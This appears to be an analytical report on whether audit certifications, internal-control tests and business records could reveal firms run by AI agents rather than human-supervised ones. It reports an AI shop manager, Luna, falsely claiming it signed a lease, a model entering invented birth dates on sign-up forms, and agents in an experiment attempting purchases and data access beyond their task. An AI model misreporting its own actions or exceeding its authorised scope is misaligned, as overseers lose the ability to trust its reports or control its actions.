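Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief, or "persons performing similar functions", to each certify that they have reviewed every annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no materially false or misleading statement and its figures fairly present the company's finances. An officer can meet these requirements without having made any business decisions.

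Section 302 also makes the signing officers responsible for the company's internal controls (U.S. Code, 2010). They must certify that they have designed the controls so that important information reaches them, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses. The SEC's version of the certificate lets officers have the controls designed "under our supervision", so software could probably design them if an officer supervised it. The AI-directed retailer's signatory could not truthfully sign the certificate, because they supervise nothing.

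But the two retailers' certificates would be identical, because the SEC prescribes the text and doesn't let companies change it. Officers also can't have somebody else sign under a power of attorney, so investors would see a real person's signature on both. The SEC could later charge an officer for signing a false certificate, but the certificate wouldn't help anyone spot the firm run by AI.

A company can't weaken the certificate by moving its legal home abroad, as FindLaw's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* shows. This rules out one of the workarounds that LoPucki described for company registration.

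Section 906, which is listed among the fraud offences in the U.S. Code, requires another statement from the same two officers and adds criminal penalties. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so "willfully".

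An officer who never looks at the business may not know that its accounts are wrong. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors generally have to show that the officer suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. An officer who trusts good software may not suspect anything. If the report is accurate, certifying it is not a crime under section 906, even if the officer did not understand it.

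### What management and the auditor assess

Under section 404(a), management must assess every year whether the company's internal controls keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls too, though smaller listed companies are exempt.

The SEC's definition of internal control includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only in line with "authorizations of management and directors". This is probably the closest these rules come to requiring a human decision. But managers can authorise spending in general terms. If the board approves a policy that lets an AI agent pay suppliers up to $2 million, the board has arguably authorised every payment below that limit.

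| Duty | Wording that matters | Must a person make business decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 302, on the report | "based on the officer's knowledge" | No, the officers must review the report and vouch for it |
| Section 302, on controls | "under our supervision" | No, but the officers must supervise the design of the controls and evaluate them |
| Section 906 | "knowing" | No, the crime is vouching for a report the officer knows is deficient |
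| Section 404(a) | "authorizations of management and directors" | Only to set the limits within which others decide |
| Section 404(b) | "necessary authority and competence" | Only if the company relies on a person to perform a control |

### How an auditor tests a control

The wording in the last row comes from *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, adopted the standard in 2007, long before companies used AI agents.

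Auditors often begin with a walk-through, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important step they ask the staff what they are supposed to do, though at the AI-directed retailer there would be almost nobody to ask.

The auditor then tests whether each important control would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out, and whether it does work in practice. The PCAOB ranks the ways of gathering evidence from weakest to strongest: asking someone, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control independently. Asking is never enough by itself. If a signatory says they review everything, the auditor still needs evidence of review, such as a query the signatory sent to a supplier or a payment they stopped.

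Auditors also look at segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can both make an error and hide it. For example, whoever adds a new supplier shouldn't also approve payments to it. The standard lets companies with few accounting staff use other controls instead. Either retailer could give the two jobs to separate AI agents, but agents built on the same model might both accept a forged invoice.

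Management override occurs when a senior manager bypasses the controls, such as by ordering a false entry in the accounts. The standard requires auditors to check for protection against this. At the AI-directed retailer, the larger risk may be that the software can bypass the signatory, so an auditor would want to know whether an agent can raise its own spending limit.

The standard generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that relies on an individual, provided the company's general IT controls work. That is reasonable for a program that applies a fixed rule the same way every time, but less so for an AI model, whose answers can vary. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* argues that auditors and managers need a different mindset for such systems, with continuous monitoring instead of a check at one point in time.

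### A payment approved in four seconds

Suppose an AI agent at the AI-directed retailer proposes to pay a supplier $1.8 million for 150,000 pans. Company policy requires the finance chief to review any payment above $100,000. The log shows that the finance chief approved the proposal four seconds after it arrived. That month the finance chief approved 240 such payments, also in about four seconds each, and rejected none. The month's reviews took 16 minutes in total, compared with the 40 hours they would have taken at ten minutes per payment.

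The auditor would probably ask for:

- the written policy, including what the finance chief is supposed to check and who gave the agent its authority
- the contract, the invoice and the warehouse's record that the pans arrived
- the agent's log, showing the model version, its instructions, its main inputs and outputs, and the approval
- a list of past payments that the finance chief questioned or changed, and what happened next
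- a list of everyone, and every program, able to change the agent's instructions or limits.

COSO, the group behind the most widely used framework for internal control, issued guidance in February 2026. Deloitte's summary of it recommends keeping logs like this one and suggests monitoring how often people override the AI.

The absence of rejections suggests that the finance chief wasn't checking the agent's proposals, but how strongly depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If 2% of its proposals contained an error that a careful reviewer would catch, the chance of 240 proposals in a row without one would be 0.98 to the power of 240, or about 0.8%, and the auditor could be fairly sure that the finance chief wasn't checking. If the error rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 79%, and the auditor could conclude very little from the lack of rejections.

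The control could pass or fail depending on how the company describes it. If the policy requires the finance chief to read the contract and compare the price, the control fails, because nobody can do that in four seconds. If the finance chief only has to confirm that a screen shows no warnings, four seconds might be enough, and the auditor would focus on whether the warnings work.

The company could also stop relying on the finance chief and tell the auditor that its control is a program that blocks any payment unless the order, the invoice and the delivery record agree. The auditor could repeat this match for a sample of payments and test who can change the program. If the results were good, the control would pass with no human reviewing any individual payment. This seems the most likely outcome at a well-run company, and it seriously limits the audit as a way to find AI-directed firms.

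A pricing decision would pass an audit even more easily. If the agent sets the price of a pan at $38 and the company records each sale at $38, the accounts are right even if $38 is a foolish price. The auditor would check that customers paid the authorised price, and the board might have authorised any price the agent chose between $30 and $50.

The AI-directed retailer would have more trouble with the assessment of the company as a whole. The auditor must judge whether the audit committee understands and oversees financial reporting, and the standard treats ineffective oversight as a sign of a material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that the controls might miss a material error in the accounts, and a company with even one can't call its controls effective. If the signatory couldn't explain the business and the committee had never asked about it, the auditor might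 well find a material weakness. The company would have to publish that finding, whereas no record of a private firm would reveal as much. But the published description might mention only poor oversight, which is also a problem at many companies run entirely by people.

### What regulators and audit firms have said about AI

Regulators and audit firms agree that people remain responsible when they use AI. Crowe's *AI in Financial Reporting* holds the finance chief who signs the certifications ultimately accountable for its use. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) reports that guidance from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which covers AI agents, likewise holds auditors accountable for audits that use AI.

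It is less clear how much a responsible person has to check. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, came closest to answering this in a statement on 3 December 2026, which Targeted News Service lists as *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. The title reflects an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*).

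According to a Chinese summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl wants companies to do more human review while an AI system's reliability is unproven. They may gradually stop checking every output in real time, but they must keep human oversight. Hohl regards excessive reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability. Managers remain responsible for the system's design, use, results and monitoring, and can't pass that responsibility to a software supplier.

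This position would allow the automated payment match but not a signatory who ignores the system entirely. Between these, a company has a lot of room to decide how much oversight is enough, and SEC staff have been reluctant to set a firm rule. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, told a conference in June 2026 that the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance, according to Ho, in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. Dusza also asked whether managers know what AI their suppliers' systems contain.

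Managers can't tell the auditor about AI they don't know they are using. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) warns of "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting software, which can affect how companies route and review work and what the evidence of a review looks like. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, reports that AI is now also involved in the estimates and judgements that auditors examine. These are harder to test than a payment, which an auditor can compare with a delivery note.

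Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that the SEC's Anita Doutt called in June 2025 for the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps. This safeguard would help an auditor find out why an agent chose a supplier, but it wouldn't establish that a person had considered the choice.

The PCAOB doesn't seem to have issued a standard specifically for controls that AI agents operate. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then a board member, said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology. In 2026 the board asked the public how to update its standards for AI, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*. In June it announced a process for audit firms to consult its staff on applying the standards, according to Gibson Dunn's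 *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). An audit firm unsure about the four-second approval could presumably use that process.

### Whether certification works

The best-known prosecution over certification was that of Richard Scrushy, former chief executive of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Prosecutors charged him with crimes that included false certification. His lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in 2005. Several former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty, including Weston Smith, who admitted certifying a false report. The law therefore worked against an officer who knew about the fraud, but a plausible claim of ignorance seems to have helped Scrushy.

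The SEC can bring civil cases, which are easier to prove. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false statements, as well as those who fail to certify. A 2014 case against two officers of QSGI, a computer-equipment company, is closer to the AI-directed retailer's situation. The company had reported that its chief executive helped assess its controls, which the SEC alleged was untrue. The SEC also accused the officers of hiding inventory problems from the auditor, so the chief executive's absence from the assessment might not have attracted attention on its own. Gibson Dunn reports that in August 2026 the SEC announced a new enforcement unit for accounting fraud, which could lead to more cases.

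People who think signatures change behaviour point out that officers who might go to prison have a reason to ask questions. Many officers now require subordinates to sign similar statements before signing themselves. Research on the Act as a whole gives this view some support. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Act passed, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. Since Congress passed the Act just after several scandals, its effects are hard to separate from those of the scandals.

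Peter Iliev's 2010 study had a better comparison, because the SEC had let companies below a size limit delay their section 404 reports. Companies just above the limit reported profits more cautiously than those just below it, though compliance was expensive and reduced the market value of small firms. This is fairly good evidence that assessing controls affects a company's accounts. It doesn't show whether certification by officers has an effect, because officers on both sides of the limit had to sign.

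Others see the signature as a ritual, because everyone signs the same text every quarter and a busy officer can rely on other people's signatures. In 2002 the SEC ordered the officers of several hundred large companies to certify their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share prices hardly reacted, although Beverly Hirtle found small gains among banks. Sarah Rice and David Weber found that, among companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time.

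Psychology hasn't settled whether signing a form makes people more honest, either. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more honest if they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020, the original researchers and others failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because of fabricated data. Both the original paper and the replication compared places to sign, so neither shows whether signing itself has an effect.

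The AI chipmaker Nvidia, for example, announced on 4 December 2026 that it had found material weaknesses in its controls and would file its quarterly report late. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, reports that senior managers had not disclosed relationships as company policy required, and that earlier internal reports about a former executive had not reached the right people. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026), investors should no longer rely on the company's past assessments of its controls or on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC.

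The system did eventually make Nvidia admit, in a notice signed by its finance chief, that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). But the disclosure came almost four weeks after the board had opened an investigation, and earlier assessments had missed the problem even though Nvidia is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A signatory who quietly stopped reviewing decisions made by software might be at least as hard to detect, particularly if nobody inside the company complained.

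On balance, the evidence that control audits improve accounts is better than the evidence that signing certifications makes officers pay attention. But an AI-directed firm's accounts might be very good, so control audits would be unlikely to reveal that an AI runs it.

### What would settle it

If the SEC's proposal to limit auditors' reports on controls to the largest companies took effect, researchers could compare companies just below the new $2 billion threshold with those just above it. Companies below the threshold would lose the auditor's report but keep the officers' signatures. If they began to correct their accounts more often, the auditor's work was probably adding something that the signatures couldn't. This would measure the value of the audit, but not whether officers review decisions.

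An auditor could test whether a finance chief reviews an AI agent's work by planting errors in it. With the audit committee's permission, the auditor could add ten false invoices to the agent's output before it reaches the finance chief, then cancel payment on any that the finance chief approves. A reviewer who usually catches 60% of such errors would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 trials (0.4 to the tenth power). The test would not require access to the AI model. The PCAOB could ask audit firms to try it at a sample of companies that use AI agents and publish the combined results, which would show how often an officer's approval involves any review.

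## Firms with few or no staff, and how many would be flagged by mistake

Most American businesses have no staff, so an investigator who looked for AI-directed firms among private companies with sales but no staff would have millions to sort through. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30,427,808 businesses without paid employees in 2023, up from 29,811,495 the year before. The 2023 count was more than five times the number of small firms with employees.

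Together they took in $1.8 trillion, according to a November release from the Census Bureau (2025), or about $59,000 each. The count covers businesses subject to federal income tax with receipts of at least $1,000 ($1 in construction), according to a May release from the Census Bureau (2025). Most are self-employed individuals, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), and many have never formed a company. The two kitchenware retailers would be unusual in this group for their sales, which are about 50 times the average, but not for their lack of employees.

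### Companies designed to have no staff

Some very large legal entities have no employees either. A securitisation vehicle is a company or trust that exists to hold loans, and it can hold a billion dollars of them without even having officers. A lender might sell it 50,000 car loans, which the vehicle pays for by selling bonds to investors. A servicing firm collects the borrowers' payments, a trustee represents the investors, and a contract fixes the order in which everyone gets paid.

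The SEC has adapted its rules to this. A vehicle with no chief executive can't provide the usual officer certification, so a senior officer of the servicing firm, or of the company that transferred the loans, signs one instead. The vehicle's prospectus must also describe any discretionary decisions about the loans and identify who may make them. Few forms that ordinary companies file come so close to requiring disclosure of who decides. A securitisation vehicle can manage this because its contract leaves little to decide, whereas running a kitchenware shop involves new decisions every day.

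Holding companies, which own shares or property, often have no staff, and many landlords put each building into its own LLC. An investment fund is also usually a separate legal entity with no employees, while a management company employs the traders and programmers. A fund that trades entirely by algorithm can therefore look much the same on paper as one whose managers pick the shares themselves. Trading firms that employ people can still have very few for their size. Virtu Financial, a high-speed trading firm, reported about 150 employees and more than $600 million in revenue for 2013, long before anyone could ask a language model to run a business.

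An investigator who followed the contracts would find people behind nearly all of these entities. But a list of firms without staff would include them all, even though their owners have done nothing odd.

### Small teams and one-person companies

AI has made it easier for a few people to run a large business. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written instructions, said in July 2025 that its subscriptions were worth $100 million a year, eight months after launch and with 45 employees. Gamma, which makes presentation software, announced the same revenue that November with about 50 employees. Maor Shlomo started the app builder Base44 alone and sold it to Wix in June 2025 for about $80 million, when it was six months old and had eight employees. Well-known founders, not AI, ran all three companies, which makes it hard to treat high revenue per employee as suspicious.

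China encourages one-person companies that rely heavily on AI. Its national "AI+" initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy, and local governments support one-person companies, in some cities with cheap offices and subsidised computing power. Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026) presents an article by Junhai Liu, a law professor at Renmin University, who points out that officials use the term "one-person company" inconsistently. Some policies include sole traders and household businesses, while others cover only limited companies with one human shareholder.

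Liu argues that heavy use of AI does not change a company's legal form, and that the software still cannot be a shareholder or director. In Liu's view, the company that deploys and benefits from an AI system should normally bear the consequences of the system's actions, and the company's duties to take care and keep records should grow with the system's autonomy. If it is unclear which business a customer dealt with, Liu says courts should look at the registration, how the parties made and performed the contract, where the money went, and who controlled the algorithm.

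The last of these would reveal a lot about the AI-directed retailer, but a court would consider it only after a dispute. Liu also suggests that a human should confirm important matters and be able to take over in an emergency. A company that followed this advice properly would be human-supervised, at least for its biggest decisions. For now, a Chinese official who flagged every company with one person and a lot of software would mostly flag companies that other officials had encouraged people to start.

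### Andon Market

The best-documented shop run by an AI agent is Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and a budget of $100,000. Luna ran at first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store*, Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, arranged the internet connection and rubbish collection, and interviewed about 20 job applicants with its camera off. It hired two of them.

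Humans did much of what the law or a bank requires. Andon Labs staff opened the bank account and were still approving significant purchases when the store opened. Luna told NBC News that it had signed the lease, but a human had to sign it, and Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, told Good Morning America that the two of them had done so. Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, said that some of these steps legally require a handwritten signature and a notary. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Petersson as saying that Luna sometimes struggled with permits.

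| Record | Who appears on it |
|---|---|
| Lease | The two founders, according to Good Morning America |
| Bank account | Andon Labs staff opened it, according to NBC News |
| Payroll | Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer |
| Ownership | Andon Labs Inc., according to Luna |
| Permits | Nobody seems to have reported whose name is on them |

Anyone who read these records would find a start-up with human founders and two shop workers, so a search for firms without staff would miss Andon Market.

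It is also less autonomous than its publicity suggests. Petersson told Fortune that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But Luna told Sherwood News, in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, that it needs approval for large spending and changes to opening hours. Luna also said it cancelled its repeated orders of bottled water after an Andon Labs employee questioned them.

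The same thing happened with the store's most serious decision so far, the dismissal of a worker. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna took weeks to act because the staff handbook it had written had "disappeared" from its memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs admitted in a blog post on 14 August that it had to remind Luna to act. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. Andon Market therefore seems to be directed by AI on everyday matters such as prices and stock, with humans supervising the large decisions.

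Members of an online forum asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from human ones. The reply, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, was published in Luna's name and gave examples instead of logs. According to the reply, Luna had ordered tinned seafood and changed staff schedules without approval, but had asked for help with a broken checkout tool. These claims are plausible, but Luna's false statement about the lease is a reason not to rely on them.

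Luna made many other mistakes. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it struggled with a drop-down menu, and it told NBC News about a tea order, though the store didn't sell tea. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes another in its title. By September the store was short of customers and losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Human shopkeepers also overstock and lose money, so few of these errors would identify the manager as software.

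People who dealt with Luna didn't always realise it was an AI. The painter who eventually decorated the shop found out only by confronting Luna. Luna chose not to tell job applicants unless they asked. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that the shop looks like any other boutique inside. Passers-by know that AI runs it mainly from a sign outside.

Andon Labs has since tried a version without shop workers. On 30 November 2026 it let three AI models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. The models made 12 sales worth $825.91 in total. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 altogether, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. None took in $1,000, the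 minimum for the Census count outside construction.

Sign-up forms were an obstacle for two of the three models because they chose to answer honestly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to invent a birth date because that would be a false statement about identity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented birth date. The AI-directed retailer's signatory could give a real one.

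### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that 3,000 of America's 30 million staffless businesses are AI-directed, and that a government agency develops a very accurate way to flag them, perhaps a computer model that uses tax and payment data. It catches 90% of the AI-directed businesses and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 2,700 businesses and miss 300. It would also wrongly flag 299,970 of the other 29,997,000, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be right.

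The 30 million is rounded from the Census count, which includes many people who have no company. The other three numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many AI-directed firms exist and nobody has built such a tool. Even if the tool caught every AI-directed firm instead of 90% of them, only about 1% of its flags would be right. The result depends much more on the false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one ordinary business in 11,000.

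If an official spent four hours on each flagged business, checking them all would take about 670 officials a year. Most of the people flagged by mistake would be self-employed. A bank that closed every flagged account would cut off more than a hundred honest customers for each AI-directed firm.

More evidence would help a great deal, provided it is new. Suppose the agency next asks each flagged firm's suppliers whether they have ever dealt with a human at the firm. The suppliers say no for 80% of the AI-directed firms and 4% of the others. The agency then asks the owners of the remaining firms to explain a recent decision, and 80% of those at AI-directed firms can't, compared with 5% of the others. These percentages are also invented.

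| Evidence | AI-directed firms still suspected | Other firms still suspected | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 2,700 | 299,970 | 0.9% |
| Suppliers have never dealt with a human | 2,160 | 11,999 | 15% |
| Owner can't explain a recent decision | 1,728 | 600 | 74% |

The final list is good enough to justify a closer look at each firm on it, but the agency would have missed 1,272 of the 3,000 AI-directed firms and would have had to contact the suppliers of more than 300,000 businesses.

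The table assumes that the tests are independent, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are. An owner who leaves all the emails to software is more likely to have forgotten why a price changed, even if they review the important decisions. If 30% of the 11,999 honest owners failed the last test instead of 5%, about 3,600 would remain under suspicion and only 32% of the final suspicions would be right.

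The flag would become more useful as AI-directed firms became more common. If there were 300,000 of them instead of 3,000, 48% of the firms caught by the original flag alone would be AI-directed. The flag would be least accurate while such firms were still rare, which is when a government that wanted early warning would need it most.

A survey could at least narrow down the number of staffless businesses directed by AI. If researchers interviewed the owners of 30,000 staffless businesses chosen at random and found no AI-directed ones, they could be about 95% confident that the country had fewer than 3,000. This would work only if the interviewers could recognise an AI-directed firm and its signatory agreed to talk.

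### Looking for size, speed and links instead

People who expect AI-directed firms to stand out can reply that no sensible investigator would search all 30 million businesses. Any business that could gather serious wealth would be large, and very few businesses without staff are. Suppose 50,000 of them have sales above $1 million, and 1,000 of these are AI-directed. The same flag would then correctly identify 900 firms and wrongly flag 490, so 65% of the flagged firms would be AI-directed.

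Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that AI-directed firms are much more common among large businesses. If they were equally common at every size, only five of the 50,000 would be AI-directed, and the flag would again be right less than 1% of the time. The assumption may become reasonable if software gets better than people at making businesses grow. So far the evidence is against this, since Andon Market and all 15 of Andon Labs' online businesses were small and lost money.

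Treating rapid growth as a sign that AI runs a firm would also flag human-run firms by mistake. A kitchenware shop whose sales rise by 50% a year is doing very well, but Lovable, a software company with human founders, grew far faster. Investigators could compare each firm only with others in its own trade. That would remove most software companies from the list, but it would still flag human owners whose product had suddenly become popular.

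Links between companies seem more promising, because software can run many businesses at once more easily than a person can. An AI system might open 500 shops, each too small to attract attention, and send the profits to one place. An investigator who could follow the payments would see that the shops were part of a single large business.

Here too there are many innocent explanations. A property investor with 200 buildings may have 200 LLCs, and some professional directors in the Cayman Islands have sat on the boards of hundreds of investment funds. Shared software is weaker evidence than shared money. Andon Labs ran its 15 online businesses on its own platform, so anyone tracing them would find one company with two known founders. But in September it announced that it was opening the platform to others, and unrelated owners who used it might have very similar websites and payment patterns.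 An investigator would need to find out where the profits went before treating their shops as one business.

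## Whether any record separates human-supervised from AI-directed decisions

An investigator who had narrowed the search to one company would still have to find out whether a person reviews its decisions. This is partly a problem of definition, because people can take part in a decision to very different degrees.

### From deciding to signing

Suppose a kitchenware retailer's software drafts a contract to buy 5,000 pans from a new supplier for $60,000. The owner could play any of these roles.

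| Role | What the owner does | Trace in the firm's own files |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Works out what to buy and from whom, perhaps with the software's help | Notes, searches and messages from before the contract existed |
| Choosing among options | Picks one of three suppliers that the software shortlisted | The shortlist and the choice |
| Approving by default | Has 24 hours to object, after which the purchase goes ahead | An expired deadline, with no human action unless the owner objects |
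| Reviewing samples | Checks one contract in 20 | Comments on the contracts checked, and nothing on the rest |
| Ratifying afterwards | Approves a list of the month's purchases | An approval dated after the payment |
| Only signing | Signs whatever the software sends | A signature, and perhaps a log showing that nobody opened the file |

The supplier could receive a contract with the same signature in all six cases, because a signature records that someone accepted the document, not how they came to accept it. The supplier has little reason to ask, since a contract generally binds a person who signs it without reading it.

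The firm's own files can be ambiguous too. An owner who approves by default is supervising if they read the proposals during the 24 hours, but the files would look the same if they were on holiday. An owner who ratifies purchases afterwards can't undo the pan order, though they can tell the software to avoid that supplier next month. When an owner chooses from a shortlist, the software has already decided which suppliers are on it, so the owner has less control than it appears.

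Reviewing samples can be real supervision even though the owner never sees most decisions. If the firm signs 1,000 contracts a year and 3% of them are bad, an owner who checks 50 at random has a 78% chance of seeing at least one bad contract. The owner could then change the software's instructions for all later contracts.

### Officers who don't do the job

A machine organisation is a company in which software has taken over the most important work, though people may still do other jobs, such as looking after the computers. The handover can be explicit, as when a board puts an AI system in charge, or implicit. In an implicit handover, the chief executive keeps the title and attends meetings with important outsiders, but software prepares those meetings and handles most of their correspondence with staff. The staff approve the software's work without seriously checking it, perhaps because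 they are more likely to add mistakes than to remove them.

If a court sent the named officer of an AI-run company to prison, outsiders would see little change at first. Customers would get the same service and the remaining staff would still get paid, because the officer might not have been doing the job that goes with the title. But many companies with human managers would also survive the loss of their chief executive, so this wouldn't prove that software was in charge.

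### How well people review what AI proposes

Experiments suggest that people who really review an AI system's work don't overrule it at a fairly steady rate, which makes the two retailers harder to tell apart.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 11 actions that were necessary for its task and seven that went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

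In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of the agent's actions. They allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task and denied about 6% of the necessary ones. They spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds per decision. The 40% somewhat overstates their carelessness, because 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, they allowed 32%.

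Another 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond its task, they allowed 67% of them. They still reported a lot of control, as the other groups did, so an owner's sincere belief that they are in charge is weak evidence that they are. Nothing real was at stake in the experiment, and an owner might take more care with their own money. But an owner also has to stay alert for years, while the participants had to do so for only about 11 minutes.

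Reviewers did better in a legal setting. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people using AI to check cases in which a court can rule against someone who never responded. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some, and they generally did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone.

How often judges and recruiters follow software's advice varies between studies. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them, so frequent disagreement with software doesn't prove that a person is improving its decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people with a racially biased AI adviser chose the candidates it favoured up to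 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

These studies measure different things, so their results shouldn't be averaged, but they make it hard to set a rate of overruling below which a person must be rubber-stamping the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a more informative classification, separating people who follow correct advice, follow wrong advice, overrule correct advice or overrule wrong advice. An ordinary approval log shows only whether the person followed the advice.

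Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are mistakes. A supervising owner catches six of the mistakes and wrongly rejects four good proposals. A signatory who rejected ten proposals at random would also leave ten rejections in the log, but would probably catch none of the mistakes. An investigator could tell them apart only by knowing which proposals were mistakes, and in a business that sells pans, that may not be clear until the stock fails to sell.

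Firms could keep better records of human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests making reviewers give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agree. Written reasons would be stronger evidence of human supervision than a click, though software can write reasons too.

### Why AI-written text is not a signal

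AI-written documents don't show that AI directs a firm, because firms run by people also use AI to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimate that by the end of that period AI had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text on one distribution service, Newswire, and about 16% on another, PRNewswire. For press releases from before ChatGPT came out, the same method gave 2% to 3%, which is roughly its false-alarm rate. The method estimates a share for a large collection of documents, so it can't establish whether AI wrote a particular press release.

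The share in financial disclosures was lower in 2024, at up to 4.5% of new text. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences that American companies wrote about their risks between 2019 and 2024, which found that the number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. For there to be a percentage rise, the detector must have labelled some sentences from before the release as AI-generated, and people presumably wrote most of those.

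When journalists ask, companies are fairly open about using AI to help write financial reports. The chip-component maker ON Semiconductor used to ask AI for single paragraphs of its reports and now asks for whole sections, according to Maurer, in *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters*. Its reporting manager edits the AI's drafts less and less. ON Semiconductor has human managers, and no specific rule requires a company to disclose that AI helped write a report.

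Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would add little. Suppose it found such text at every AI-directed firm and at a quarter of the human-supervised ones. If the odds that a firm was AI-directed started at 1 to 99, finding AI text would raise them only to 4 to 99. It would not help distinguish the two retailers, because both use the same software to write their product descriptions.

Listed companies' statements about AI are not much more useful. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) notes that the SEC has no disclosure rules specifically about AI for these companies, though its general rules against misleading statements apply. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) found 6.3 times as many passages about AI per filing by S&P 500 companies in 2023–2025 as in 2017–2022, but the share describing AI that the company already used fell from about 26% to 13%. A statement that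 a company uses AI to route customers' requests would count as describing actual use but wouldn't show whether a person checks the results.

### Nate, a test in reverse

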